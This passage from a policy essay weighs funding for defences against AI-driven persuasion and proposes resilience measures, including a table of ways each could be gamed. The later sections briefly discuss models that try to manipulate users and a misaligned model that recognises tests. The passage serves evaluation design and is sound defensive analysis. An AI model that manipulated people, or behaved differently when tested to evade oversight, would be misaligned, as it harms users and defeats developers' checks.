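The answer can also differ within a route. Nobody has measured these returns, but suppose another $1 million would prevent $2 million in expected losses if it paid volunteers to repair free software, $200,000 if it bought prebunking videos, and $5 million if it paid for independent advice to officials who make irreversible decisions. Persuasion would then contain both the best purchase and the worst, and doubling its budget would be a mistake if the extra money went to the videos.

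Funders already have some of the evidence needed for such comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute funded fewer than 7% of applications, and the AI Safety Fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. A funder could ask independent reviewers to compare the best persuasion project it rejected with the weakest cyber or biology project it accepted, without telling them which was which. If reviewers usually preferred the rejected project, that funder would be neglecting persuasion. If the rejected proposals were poor, the funder should first spend money on attracting better researchers.

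This test would miss projects that nobody proposed. Researchers rarely write proposals they expect every funder to refuse, and the cancellation of American misinformation grants probably discouraged some from applying. A funder could address this by announcing a small fund for persuasion defences and seeing what proposals arrive.

The argument that defensive efforts are neglected is strongest for research that would settle which defences work. The decisive trial of prebunking would cost perhaps $1.25 million. If it had a 2% chance of stopping a government from wasting $150 million on a year of monthly videos, it would save $3 million on average. That saving depends on there being a government that might otherwise pay for the campaign. A positive result would also be valuable, because it would show governments a defence worth buying.

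Funding tests of AI models is also promising. FAR.AI's test led Google to improve Gemini, and Founders Pledge's later grant for such tests was only $500,000. One success doesn't show what the next grant would achieve, since the first tests may have found the faults that were easiest to find. There is much less evidence that defense against mass persuasion campaigns is neglected, because more money might do almost nothing to make people harder to persuade.

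### Measures of resilience and how to game them

Better measures would help funders see what their money achieved, but they would also create new targets. People whose budgets depend on a target often find a way to meet it without doing what it was meant to encourage.

| Measure | What a good result would suggest | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| How much more an accurate AI persuades people than a misleading one does | People can tell good arguments from bad ones | Choose questions on which the wrong answer is obviously wrong |
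| Share of planted bad proposals that a ministry's reviewers catch | Second opinions work | Warn the reviewers, or plant clumsy proposals |
| Time between a suspicious message and the first report of it | Staff notice attacks and warn one another | Send messages that are easy to spot |
| Share of major decisions that rest on advice from two independent sources | No single adviser controls what officials hear | Buy two products built on the same model |
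| Time a ministry needs to work normally after switching off its AI adviser | Officials could still afford to do without it | Hold the drill in a quiet week |
| Share of conversations in which a model tries to persuade users towards harm | The developer has reduced the danger at its source | Train the model only on the topics in the test |

The first measure is useful because teaching people to distrust everything would not improve the result. The planted proposals come closest to testing the danger of an AI adviser in a ministry. A minister would have to authorise the test in advance and make sure that no planted proposal could take effect, much as companies do when they send staff fake phishing emails.

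Small tests of this kind give uncertain results. If a ministry's reviewers caught nine of ten planted proposals, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If 20 ministries each faced ten proposals and together caught 180 of the 200, the range for their average would narrow to about 85% to 94%. A government could therefore use the test to judge whether its review system works in general, but not to rank ministries after a single round.

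The last measure in the table covers only half of what a developer needs to know. Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes a model's *propensity*, how often it tries to manipulate people, from its *efficacy*, how much it changes their beliefs or behaviour. A company that reported only propensity could release a model that rarely tried to manipulate anyone but was extremely good at it. Reporting only efficacy would hide how often an unsuccessful model tried, and its next version might succeed more often.

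Outsiders can make gaming harder if they run the tests, keep the questions secret and change them each year. They can also look for improvement on topics the previous test did not include. A misaligned model that recognises tests is a harder case. Records of real conversations can help, if the company protects users' privacy, but they will not reveal manipulation that nobody recognises.

Holmström and Milgrom's model also implies that rewards should be weaker when results depend heavily on luck, as the results from planted proposals in one ministry would. A funder should therefore use the early results to learn which defences to improve before tying anyone's budget to those results. If it rewarded a ministry for reporting suspicious messages faster, staff might report every odd email promptly and pay less attention to the polite, accurate adviser they consult every day.
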